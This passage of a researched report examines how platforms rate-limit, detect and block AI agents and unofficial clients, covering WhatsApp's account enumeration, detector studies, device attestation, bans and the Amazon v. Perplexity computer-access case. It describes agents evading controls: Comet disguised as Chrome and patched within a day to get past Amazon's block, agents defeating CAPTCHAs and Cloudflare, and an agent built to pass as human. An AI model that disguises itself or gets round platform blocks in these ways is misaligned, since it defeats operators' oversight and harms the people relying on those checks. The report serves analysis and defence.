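A limit's effect also depends on what it counts. Sending 500 messages to one friend uses as many tokens as sending one message to each of 500 strangers, but messaging the strangers looks much more like spam. Meta's limits for businesses therefore count how many different people a business messages. Until late 2025, WhatsApp had no effective limit of this kind on the lookup that tells users which of their contacts have accounts.

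### The University of Vienna's count of WhatsApp accounts

When a new WhatsApp user lets the app upload the phone numbers in their address book, WhatsApp's server replies with the ones that have accounts. WhatsApp can't simply remove this feature, called *contact discovery*, because people use it to find their friends. But it can also confirm that people the user has never met have accounts.

*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale search for WhatsApp accounts by researchers at the University of Vienna and SBA Research, an Austrian research centre. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they checked 63 billion possible mobile numbers and found about 3.5 billion accounts. They used an unofficial client, five WhatsApp accounts and one university server, and checked more than 100 million numbers an hour. In 2021, an earlier group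 had needed 34 days to check 50 million.

If checking each number had used one token from the bucket described above, five accounts would have needed about 800 years. Instead, the researchers met no effective limit. WhatsApp never blocked their address, and its only action against their accounts was one temporary ban, which they attributed to their own mistake. They had not tried to hide, and the address was recognisably the university's. It came with an email contact for complaints, but nobody from Meta used it. No AI agent took part and nobody passed as an ordinary user, so disguise can't explain why WhatsApp failed to stop them.

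For each account, the researchers could collect the phone number, the public encryption keys and, if the owner had left them visible to everyone, the profile picture and a short "about" text. They obtained no messages. About 57 per cent of accounts had a visible picture. Even confirming that a number has an account can be dangerous for its owner in China or Myanmar, which ban WhatsApp. A list of registered numbers also stays useful to spammers for years: about half the numbers from a Facebook leak published in 2021 were still active on WhatsApp. The team deleted its data before publishing the paper.

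Meta was slow to react. In September 2024, before the count began, members of the team reported that these parts of WhatsApp's server seemed to have little or no rate limiting. Meta marked a second report, in March 2025, as a duplicate. In April the team told Meta that it had carried out a large-scale count. Meta closed that report as "not applicable", and the researchers reopened it. Meta asked for a meeting and a delay only in late August, after the researchers sent a draft with a publication date.

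The repair then took about a month. WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of their own account, and caps the number. It also uses the estimate in machine-learning models meant to recognise scrapers early. It separately limits how many public pictures and "about" texts a user can retrieve. The researchers tested the changes and confirmed by early October 2025 that they worked. The University of Vienna describes the problem as addressed.

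WhatsApp said that the researchers had compiled basic public information in a way that "exceeded our intended limits", and that it had already been working on some of the new defences. According to TechSpot, the researchers object that they met no meaningful restrictions. Their objection is hard to dismiss, since whatever limits WhatsApp intended did not stop four months of queries from the same address.

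The new cap is a clear improvement on counting requests because it counts only new strangers, so a user can look up the same relatives every day without using up the allowance. But the cap applies to each account separately. With a hypothetical cap of 10,000 people, an operator would need 350,000 accounts to find all 3.5 billion again, which is a serious obstacle to mass collection. It would not, however, stop an agent from sending a false request for money to a hundred of its owner's contacts, because the agent needn't look up anyone new.

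### What abuse detection relies on

A rate limit applies the same rule to everyone, while abuse detection estimates how likely a particular account or visit is to be abusive, usually by combining several weak signals into a score. For example, Cloudflare combines known fingerprints, checks that run in the browser, and machine learning to score how likely a request is to be automated (Xu and Li, 2026, *Proof-of-Agentness*).

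A platform can look for signs of an agent in the timing of an account's activity, such as the gaps between actions, how soon a reply follows a message, and whether the account is ever inactive. People who schedule posts or work night shifts can look odd by these measures too. The platform can also check the browser's version, screen size, fonts and other traits, which together form a *fingerprint*. A fingerprint can expose a program that misidentifies itself, but an agent in the user's own browser may have the same fingerprint as the user.

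Network signals include the IP address, its reputation, and technical details of how the client sets up an encrypted connection. Recipients can also report a message. A report gives some evidence of harm, while the other signals mostly show that an account is unusual. But a report comes only after the message has arrived, and people are probably slower to report a friend's account than a stranger's.

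Platforms that can read their users' messages can search them for known scams. WhatsApp's server cannot do this with personal chats because they are end-to-end encrypted. Unless a recipient reports a message and includes the decrypted text, WhatsApp has mainly *metadata*, which is information about a message other than its content, such as the sender, recipient, time and device.

Gegenhuber and colleagues could often infer a phone's operating system, its approximate age and how active its owner was from public keys and related metadata. They also found about 2.3 million public keys in use on more than one device, although each device should create its own. Some of the accounts sharing keys showed signs of romance or cryptocurrency scams, and the researchers argue that WhatsApp should have noticed. But WhatsApp traced some of the reuse to a fault in its own Android app, which could fail to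 create new keys after a logout or a change of number. Banning every account with a shared key would therefore have banned some innocent users.

Metadata is less useful to WhatsApp for detecting an agent on a linked device. About 9 per cent of the accounts in the Vienna study, or roughly 300 million, had a linked device, so having one is hardly suspicious. WhatsApp could notice a sudden flood of messages, like the 500 that an OpenClaw agent sent over iMessage, but the dental clinic's single false request for $200 would look like any other message.

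### False alarms when harmless agents look suspicious

As with searches for meaning-based markers, a low error rate still produces many false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a platform's 1,000,000 sessions are abusive, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 9,500 abusive sessions and 9,900 harmless ones, so only 49 per cent of its flags are correct.

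Now suppose agents run 50,000 of the harmless sessions, and the detector flags 40 per cent of these because they are fast, regular or otherwise unlike a person's. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

| | All harmless sessions are human | 50,000 harmless sessions are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive sessions flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Harmless human sessions flagged | 9,900 | 9,400 |
| Harmless agent sessions flagged | 0 | 20,000 |
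| Total flags | 19,400 | 38,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 24% |

The detector catches the same share of abuse as before and is no more likely to flag harmless people. Its flags are only half as reliable because harmless agents, a new group of visitors, resemble abusive ones. Agents account for 5 per cent of harmless sessions but 68 per cent of false alarms.

If the platform suspended every flagged account, about three quarters of the suspended accounts would belong to users who had harmed nobody, though some of them might have broken its terms by using an agent. Anthropic made such errors in January 2026, when it mistakenly banned Claude users. Employees could review each flag first, but they would have twice as many to review. The platform could also make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more abuse.

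Exempting everything that looks like an agent would bring the share of correct flags back to about half, but it would also exempt fraudsters who use agents. A better option is to identify agents as a separate group and judge them by what they do. How well this works depends on how well a platform can distinguish agents from people.

### How well detectors recognise browser agents

Some existing detectors may catch more than 40 per cent of agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to distinguish people from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three detectors classified 30 to 39 per cent of the sessions as human and the rest as bots. The fourth classified every session as a bot.

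The researchers count a session that passed as human as a failure, which makes sense for a website that wants to know about every agent. For a website that wants to stop abuse, the sessions detected as agents are a problem too. If the platform in the example flagged harmless agents at the same rates as these four detectors, only 14 to 19 per cent of its flags would be right.

Giving the detectors a third category, "agent", solved both problems in the experiment. The retrained models recognised every agent session. However, all the sessions came from one AI model using one common automation tool, and the signs that identified them came from the tool rather than from how the model reasoned. The bots were simulated, and the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots. Repeating the test without the measurements most affected by this difference in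 tasks gave the same result for agents.

Two other studies compared different kinds of signal. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Seven agents, including Comet and ChatGPT Agent, each visited it 1,000 times, and 56 students did the same tasks. Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents, including OpenClaw, to copies of a simple website with different defences, and compared these visits with their own browsing and with visits by conventional automation tools.

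Both teams then trained software to identify which agent or tool was behind each visit, or whether it was a person, which is harder than separating people from machines. The studies use different scores. Accuracy is the share of visits identified correctly. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of each kind of visit that the software finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

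| Signals used | Accuracy in Fayolle and colleagues | F1 in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | Not tested |
| Details of the encrypted connection | 45% | Not tested |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% | 0.82 |
| Typing, scrolling and pointer movement | Not tested | Above 0.99 |
| All of the study's signals | 99% | 1.00 |

Network signals worked well for agents in the cloud but poorly for agents on the user's computer, because they share its address and often its connection details. Browser fingerprints can fail for a similar reason. In the study by Wang and colleagues, three agents on the same Mac had identical fingerprints, so the software confused them with one another.

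Behaviour was the best signal, but its accuracy depended on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser fingerprint kept it above 0.93. A shop that trained a detector on its checkout page therefore shouldn't expect it to work as well on its customer forum.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score for detection software tested on six agent systems, human visitors and three conventional crawlers. The software used request timing, connection details and behaviour. After three requests, its F1 score was only a little above 0.6. In the study by Wang and colleagues, detection stopped improving after about one minute with all signals and three minutes with behaviour alone. Most of their agents finished a task within three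 minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour might recognise an agent only after it had placed the order.

Xu and Li, by contrast, wanted websites to be able to admit agents while keeping out simple scripts that submit junk at almost no cost. They recorded 720 visits by twelve people, six bot set-ups and three agent set-ups across three shopping tasks. Four classifiers separated the three groups with an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent on tasks not used in training. This is lower than Kang's perfect score, but the test was harder.

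Xu and Li also tried asking the visitor a question about a long passage of text, which a language model should understand and a simple script should not. Eight models answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly. A correct answer could show that a language model took part in the visit, but a fraudster's model would pass as easily as a customer's.

### From test sites to real platforms

The tools that websites use did worse than the researchers' software. OpenClaw got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free protection. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, also got past them all with one of the two models tested. The researchers' software could still identify both agents from the recorded data. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of their seven agents, Manus, probably because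 Manus identifies itself. Neither study tested Cloudflare's paid service, which might do better.

The near-perfect scores are also based on very few people. Wang and colleagues collected 546 human sessions and kept about a fifth of their data for testing, which leaves roughly 109 human sessions in the test set. Even if the detector made no mistakes on those, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be close to 3 per cent. On a website with a million human sessions, that would mean mistaking up to 27,000 for agents. Real visitors also vary more than a group of students. Someone who uses dictation software or a screen reader, for example, may type and move around a page in ways that resemble automation.

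Most of the agents in these studies were products running in their ordinary settings. Some had modes advertised as stealthy, which often made them easier to recognise. But in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent specifically to pass as a person, and it got past all the checks in their own benchmark. The high detection rates therefore apply to agents whose makers put little effort into disguising them or did it badly. Those probably include most agents that ordinary customers use, but not the agents of the operators a platform most needs to find.

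Detecting agents by their behaviour also intrudes on everyone else's privacy, because a website has to record how all its visitors type, scroll and move the pointer to find the few who type like a machine. A bank may be able to justify this for transfers, but it is harder to justify when someone is reading a news article.

Even this method is mostly unavailable for messaging accounts, because the browser studies measured behaviour with scripts on their own web pages, and an agent that reaches WhatsApp through an independent client never loads such a page. WhatsApp can still see the address and connection, but these were the weakest signals in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues. It also has the timing of messages, the pattern of contacts, and reports from recipients, though recipients may think they are writing to a friend.

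## How platforms shut out unofficial clients

Platforms often can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent or a person is using an account, so they also try to control which programs connect. They can forbid a program in their terms, make it prove what it is, block its connection, or suspend the account it uses.

### Terms on automated access

WeChat's user agreement bars people from automating the app with software that Tencent has not approved. The rule applies even if the software does no harm, so it also covers an assistant that taps through the official app, as Doubao did.

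Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and to visit only the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. An agent has to log in to buy something for a customer, but Amazon bars agents from logged-in areas even if they identify themselves. A shopping agent that identifies itself therefore gains no access and becomes easier to block.

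eBay already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without its permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares that wording with the new version, which adds examples: "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots", and any process that tries to place orders without human review. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* gives the start date as February 20, 2026. Because these are only examples, an agent that asks its user to approve every order apparently still needs eBay's permission.

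eBay says the rules let it apply safeguards and usage limits. It also makes exceptions. Its instructions to bots on the shopping-cart pages turn away every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, as CX Network reports. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban spares ChatGPT too, because eBay had partnered with its maker to test an agent.

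Terms of service mostly restrain developers who can be identified and have something to lose. WhatsApp added to the pressure in 2019 by announcing that it would sue people and companies linked to abuse such as automated or bulk messaging, according to SecurityWeek. But someone who runs a private script may never read the terms, and the terms don't prevent the script from connecting.

### Making the client prove what it is

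A copied client works because the server accepts its claim to be the official app. *Device attestation* requires evidence from the phone instead. When the app connects, the server sends it a random number. The app passes the number to the phone's attestation service, which returns a signed statement about the app and the device. The server checks the signature and the number. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity work broadly this way. A copy on a rented server can't produce a valid statement, and it can't reuse an old one because the number changes each time.

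Attestation confirms that the app and phone are genuine, so it doesn't stop an agent that operates the genuine app on a genuine phone. Google's service can also report that another program may be capturing the screen or controlling the phone, but it leaves accessibility tools that Google has reviewed out of these reports. An app that refuses to run after such a report would stop some phone agents, but it could also lock out someone who relies on an assistive tool that Google has not reviewed. A phone whose owner has replaced its operating system may fail attestation even when the owner uses the official app by hand.

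Web browsers have no widely accepted way to prove which program is running. Google proposed one in 2023 and dropped it after critics warned that websites could use it to exclude independent browsers. WhatsApp Web runs in a browser, so WhatsApp has to accept clients that can't provide this proof. Baileys, the library that OpenClaw uses, connects the same way WhatsApp Web does.

*Token binding* guards against the use of borrowed session tokens. At login, the client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key in protected storage, and gives the server the public key. After that, the server accepts the token only with a fresh signature made with the private key. If a thief or a harness copies the token to another computer without the private key, requests from that computer fail.

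Binding a token to a key protects users from token theft with little inconvenience, but it doesn't restrict the token to a particular program. A harness on the same computer may be able to use the same key. A copied client that handles the login itself can create its own keys and receive a properly bound token. Baileys already has its own key, as every WhatsApp linked device does. To restrict a token to its official client, a platform would also need attestation at login.

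### Protocol changes and warnings

A platform can also change the format its client and server use to exchange data. It updates the official app to match, and WhatsApp's terms require users to accept such updates. An unofficial client may stop working until its developers work out what changed.

WhiskeySockets (2026), the project that maintains Baileys, described this work in the notes for its spring release, its first in over five months. The lead developer listed restrictions, warnings, bans and random logouts among the difficulties since September, and the new version supports a changed QR code format for linking devices. The notes don't show that WhatsApp changed anything in order to break unofficial clients, and ordinary development could have had the same effect.

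Protocol changes usually stop a maintained unofficial client only for a while. The Baileys developers test every change to their unofficial WhatsApp library on Bartender, an imitation of WhatsApp's server that they built. Each repair may also make an unofficial client more like the official one. The platform can't drop an old format without cutting off people who use outdated versions of the official app, including those whose phones are too old to run the update.

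WhatsApp is also developing a milder measure. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a safety warning for unofficial Web clients* describes a notice on the linked-devices screen that asks the owner to switch to the official client. The owner can dismiss it, but it keeps returning until they switch. WABetaInfo reports that WhatsApp already detects unofficial web clients in the background. If so, WhatsApp does not immediately disconnect every unofficial client it detects.

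A warning could help people who don't know what they have installed. *MAL-2026-4369*, an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, describes another tampered version of Baileys that, like lotusbail, could let an outsider link a device to the owner's account. But the same warning would presumably appear for the genuine Baileys, so an owner who deliberately runs OpenClaw may learn to ignore it. The warning can also appear for browser extensions that put WhatsApp Web inside a different interface, possibly including one that a partially sighted person uses for larger text.

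### Blocks and challenges at the network edge

A network company such as Cloudflare or Akamai can block a request before it reaches the website, based on the client's declared name, its IP address or that address's reputation. If these signals are inconclusive, the company can send a *challenge*, such as a script for the browser to run or a CAPTCHA.

These measures stop simple scripts with little effort, and a single rule can block an agent that identifies itself. They work less well against an agent that uses a real browser, which can run the platform's script as any other visitor's browser would.

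Challenges also burden people who don't use agents. Someone on a mobile network or VPN may share an IP address with a scraper and have to solve puzzles meant for the scraper. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle, and an audio version doesn't help someone who is also deaf. A person who can't use a mouse may rely on an agent to operate the page, and blocking agents removes that assistive tool.

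### LinkedIn's search for browser extensions

A website can also look for unwanted software on the visitor's computer. In April 2026, Jeff Ganan sued LinkedIn on behalf of a proposed class of Chrome users in the United States. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that LinkedIn probed every Chrome visitor's browser for thousands of extensions and built a fingerprint from dozens of details about the device. The list of extensions it checked for reportedly grew from 461 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in 2026.

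LinkedIn has not denied detecting certain extensions, but says it does so mainly to prevent fraud, scams and automated data collection. It also says it does not use the results to infer sensitive personal characteristics. Marketing Edge reports that the security news site BleepingComputer confirmed the scanning in Chrome, Edge, Brave and Opera as recently as April. This is good evidence that LinkedIn ran the scan, but it doesn't show what the company did with the results.

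Ganan and another plaintiff, Nicholas Farrell, argue that extensions can reveal a person's religion, politics, health or search for a new job. Exposing a job search could be especially awkward on a network that the person's employer also uses. Both plaintiffs rely partly on the CFAA, which platforms also invoke against agents.

The search is also a crude way to find agents. It can detect an extension that the visitor has never used on LinkedIn, and it would miss an agent that controls the browser from outside. LinkedIn has a legitimate interest in finding scraping tools. That would justify checking for tools it has seen in use on its site, but probably not checking for 6,000 extensions.

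### What is known about WhatsApp bans

WhatsApp's terms let the company suspend an account at any time and for any reason, and prohibit a user who loses one from creating another without permission. WhatsApp's *About account bans* gives spam, scams and risks to users' safety as examples of grounds for a ban. It doesn't mention agents or unofficial clients, but it refers to the terms, which prohibit automatic messaging.

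WhatsApp bans tens of millions of accounts a month, often without a recent user report, according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*. In 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that it was banning two million a month, a fifth of them at registration. Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026) lists 4,429,500 bans in India alone in October 2026, of which 1,052,700, or 24 per cent, came before any user had reported the account.

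None of these totals separates agents from spammers, so outsiders can't use them to estimate the risk of connecting an agent. WhatsApp says only that the Indian figures cover accounts that broke Indian law or its terms. If most of the other 76 per cent followed user reports, an agent that writes to its owner's friends is probably safer than one that writes to strangers.

Accounts from outside the company are more specific but have little evidence behind them. In *WhatsApp will soon let users chat with third-party AI agents*, Mendes (2026) writes that many users found that connecting an agent could get their account banned, but cites only a blog post. The Baileys developer's account is closer to first-hand, but it mentions bans without giving numbers or causes. OpenClaw, whose users bear the risk, describes its WhatsApp connection as "production-ready" without mentioning bans alongside that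 description.

On August 3, 2026, WhatsApp put a number of accounts under review for 24 hours and blocked all their features. It notified users that it was checking their activity and device information. The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026) quotes one affected person who used only the official app and needed WhatsApp for work. "Sometimes we get this wrong," a spokesperson said in The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) reports that the company did not specify what had triggered the reviews, so there is no basis for counting them as action against agents.

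Owners of personal accounts also get little explanation. The ban notice reads, "This account is not allowed to use WhatsApp," and the owner can request a review in the app. By contrast, Meta says it gives a company on the Business Platform a summary of the policy it broke, examples of what the policy allows, and advice on avoiding another violation. A personal user may not know whether their agent, a thief's linked device or a mistake by WhatsApp caused the ban, which makes it hard to appeal the ban or prevent another.

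### Restrictions on linked devices

WhatsApp can also limit an account without banning it. The details come mainly from companies that sell unofficial connections. Whapi.Cloud's *Account on linked devices is restricted and the message status is "failed"* and GREEN-API both describe temporary restrictions, but they disagree about the effects:

| Action during the restriction | Whapi.Cloud | GREEN-API |
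|---|---|---|
| Linked device writes in an active chat | Works | Blocked |
| Linked device writes to a new contact | Blocked | Blocked |
| Phone writes to an existing contact | Works | Works |
| Phone writes to a new contact | Works | Blocked |

They may be describing different penalties. The Baileys release gives Whapi.Cloud's version some support, because it added functions for handling a timed restriction and limits on new chats. Sellers of unofficial connections have a reason to make penalties sound mild, while promoters of the official API have a reason to make them sound severe. For example, *WhatsApp Business Account Restricted or Banned* (Baker, 2025) says that Meta greatly increased its automated detection of "unofficial" behaviour in 2025, and offers an official API product as the way to avoid trouble.

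If Whapi.Cloud is right, the restriction is better targeted than a ban. Suppose an agent starts sending a false request for money to a hundred of its owner's contacts. WhatsApp could block the messages to people the owner hasn't written to for a while, because it treats those chats as new. The owner could still use the phone to warn everybody. But the agent could also still reach people in active chats, who are perhaps the most likely to believe it.

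### Keeping out rivals

A platform that decides which software may connect can also exclude its competitors. Meta has its own chatbot, and from January 15, 2026, it barred AI companies from WhatsApp's business API if their main offering there was a language model, 9to5Mac reported. The rule shut general assistants such as ChatGPT out of an app with about three billion users, but it would probably have allowed a dental clinic's booking assistant.

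WhatsApp later readmitted rival chatbots in Europe and then, in March, in Brazil, according to CPaaS Intel's *After Europe, WhatsApp will let rival AI companies offer chatbots in Brazil* (2026). Where the ban remained, rival assistants could not use the business API, and the terms for personal accounts barred them from using a linked device. Security can justify strict conditions for access, but it doesn't explain why a platform would refuse a competitor that meets them.

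### How blocking can make agents harder to trace

Closing the official interface may push some agents onto unofficial ones. Conversion System's *WhatsApp AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a set-up guide for marketing agencies, calls OpenClaw's linked-device connection the most popular workaround after Meta's January rule. The guide promotes this kind of set-up, and no independent count supports the claim. But if an agency did switch, Meta could no longer trace its messages to a registered company.

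The same can happen on a website. Suppose 60 agents visit a shop under their own names and 40 pose as people. The shop blocks the 60, and half of them return posing as people. The total falls from 100 to 70, but all 70 are now disguised, up from 40, so the shop can't identify any of them.

The shop can offset this by catching disguised agents. Let *D* be the number of declared agents it blocks, *s* the share of those that return in disguise, and *H* the number already in disguise. The disguised group grows to *H* + *sD*, so the shop must catch more than *sD* / (*H* + *sD*) of it to leave fewer disguised agents than before. In the example, this threshold is 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked a much smaller share of agents.

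No one knows how many blocked agents would return in disguise. In Cloudflare's 2025 test, ChatGPT's bot stopped when it was refused access, but Perplexity's apparently did not. Blocking will probably drive away many of the agents whose makers a platform could have contacted, as Anthropic contacted OpenCode's, while more of the agents it can't trace will remain.

A bank may reasonably accept this for transfers, since a single mistaken payment can be serious and the bank can ask the customer to confirm each transfer. A shop that blocks agents from comparing prices prevents much less harm, and it may no longer know which visitors are agents.

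## Who accesses a site when an agent acts: US computer-access law

In August 2025, Amazon put up a technical block against the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got past it, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyers. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the equivalent California law. Legislators wrote both laws with hackers in mind, long before customers could send a program to shop for them. The case depended on who accesses a website when an agent acts on it, a question the legislators had not considered.

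### What a platform has to prove

The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a company in Amazon's position must show:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
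4. The information came from a "protected computer".
5. The conduct caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Two of these elements are rarely in doubt. The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every web server, and an agent that reads a page has obtained information. Disputes about agents therefore mostly concern access, authorisation and loss.

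Loss can include the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion. Amazon's lawyers counted the staff time that went into tracing Comet and building countermeasures. A large company can easily spend $5,000 on a dispute with another company, but it might not spend that much on a single person's agent. An engineer paid $100 an hour would have to work on the problem for 50 hours. A large plaintiff can also fail to meet the requirement. Ryanair won a jury verdict in 2024 against the travel company Booking over scraping of the airline's ticketing portal, but the judge set it aside the next year because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss.

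California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) has no $5,000 minimum, and it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes* it to be accessed. Its definition of access is also wider and includes causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions.

### Permission, purpose and public pages

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the closest precedent to a dispute about agents. Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks into one place. In 2008 it offered users a chance to win $100 for recruiting friends, and when they clicked to take part, it sent promotional messages to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

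The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power had no authorisation once it received Facebook's letter refusing access, even though Power's users had given permission. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw the visitor out and forbid a return, despite the friend's consent. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A letter to a specific company therefore carries more weight under the CFAA than a ban on agents in terms that every user accepts.

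*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by getting into files, folders or databases that are off limits, not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

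In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn demanded by letter that hiQ stop, much as Facebook had done with Power. But anyone could read the profiles without logging in, so there was no gate to lower. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and found only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether scraping public data is access "without authorization". Ropes & Gray slightly overstate the ruling when they summarise it as holding that such scraping is not. LinkedIn later won its claim that hiQ had breached their contract.

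These decisions are difficult to reconcile fully. In *Power Ventures*, a letter ended the company's permission even though its users could still log in. The comparison with a gate suggests instead that permission depends on whether the computer system lets the person through. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

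### NSO's imitation of WhatsApp

The defendant in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* is an Israeli company that sells spyware called Pegasus. NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app and built a modified client that imitated it and sent specially crafted messages through WhatsApp's servers. In 2019, these messages were used to install Pegasus on about 1,400 phones.

NSO argued that its messages had passed through WhatsApp's servers like any other user's. In December 2024, a federal judge in California rejected this argument and found NSO liable under the CFAA and the CDAFA, ruling that it had exceeded its authorisation by using the modified client to draw information from the targets' phones through those servers. A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. That October, the judge cut the award to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

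The judgment does not make every imitation client illegal. Baileys, which OpenClaw uses, is also an imitation client, but its ordinary users read messages that WhatsApp would deliver to their accounts anyway, while NSO broke into strangers' phones. Nobody disputed who was operating NSO's client, whereas that question was the main issue in Amazon's case.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The companies had clashed before Comet existed. In November 2024, according to Kaba, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's Assistant was shopping in customers' own accounts while identified as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. After the failed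 block and further complaints, Amazon sent the letter of October 31, which gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after receiving the letter. In her view, it did not matter that customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. She also ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

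The order never took full effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could seek relief from the Ninth Circuit, which put the order on hold in the week it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia. On August 4, Tung and the two other judges unanimously lifted the injunction, even though Amazon should have won on the key analogy, since Power's users had also handed over a key.

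Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on August 18. According to MLex's (2026) summary of the petition, Amazon argued that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to follow an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the petition on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

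### Why the court found that the user had access

In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, the court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had validly withdrawn permission. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Following *Van Buren*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of it. It then considered two ways Perplexity might have entered.

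One was through its own servers, but the court found that only the browser on the user's computer communicates directly with Amazon's servers.

The other was through the Assistant. Under the CFAA, liability falls on "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so the court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

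Although the Assistant is a tool, a company could still be liable for access it gains with one, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited, which McCarthy (2026) quotes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, includes companies. The court therefore had to decide who was using the Assistant.

The fact that the requests came from the user's machine also cannot be enough to make the user the one who accessed the site. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to raid a bank account has surely accessed the bank's system, although the bank sees only the laptop. With Comet, by contrast, the user asked for the printer ink, was logged in to their own account and started the Assistant. Perplexity's model chose the clicks, but did so to carry out the user's request. The ruling is persuasive for a short errand like this, but would be less so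 if the user said only "keep the house supplied" and the Assistant shopped for months without further instructions.

The court also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in a civil suit too, because the same words define both the crime and the civil claim. If Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers illegally, the customers who sent the Assistant there might be guilty of helping it do so. The court doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for using a browser to shop.

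The court was less convincing on California's law. It accepted that "access" is broader there, but said the focus is still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. Perplexity's instructions do seem to cause input to Amazon's servers, even if they pass through the user's computer first. Two parties can both cause the same access, which weakens the court's possible reply that the user is the real cause because nothing happens until the user asks. Legislators presumably added "causing to be accessed" to reach someone besides the person who accesses the computer.

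To keep the injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without it. Amazon complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The court thought that this harm was abstract and that customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. It found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

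### Amazon's case and the replies to it

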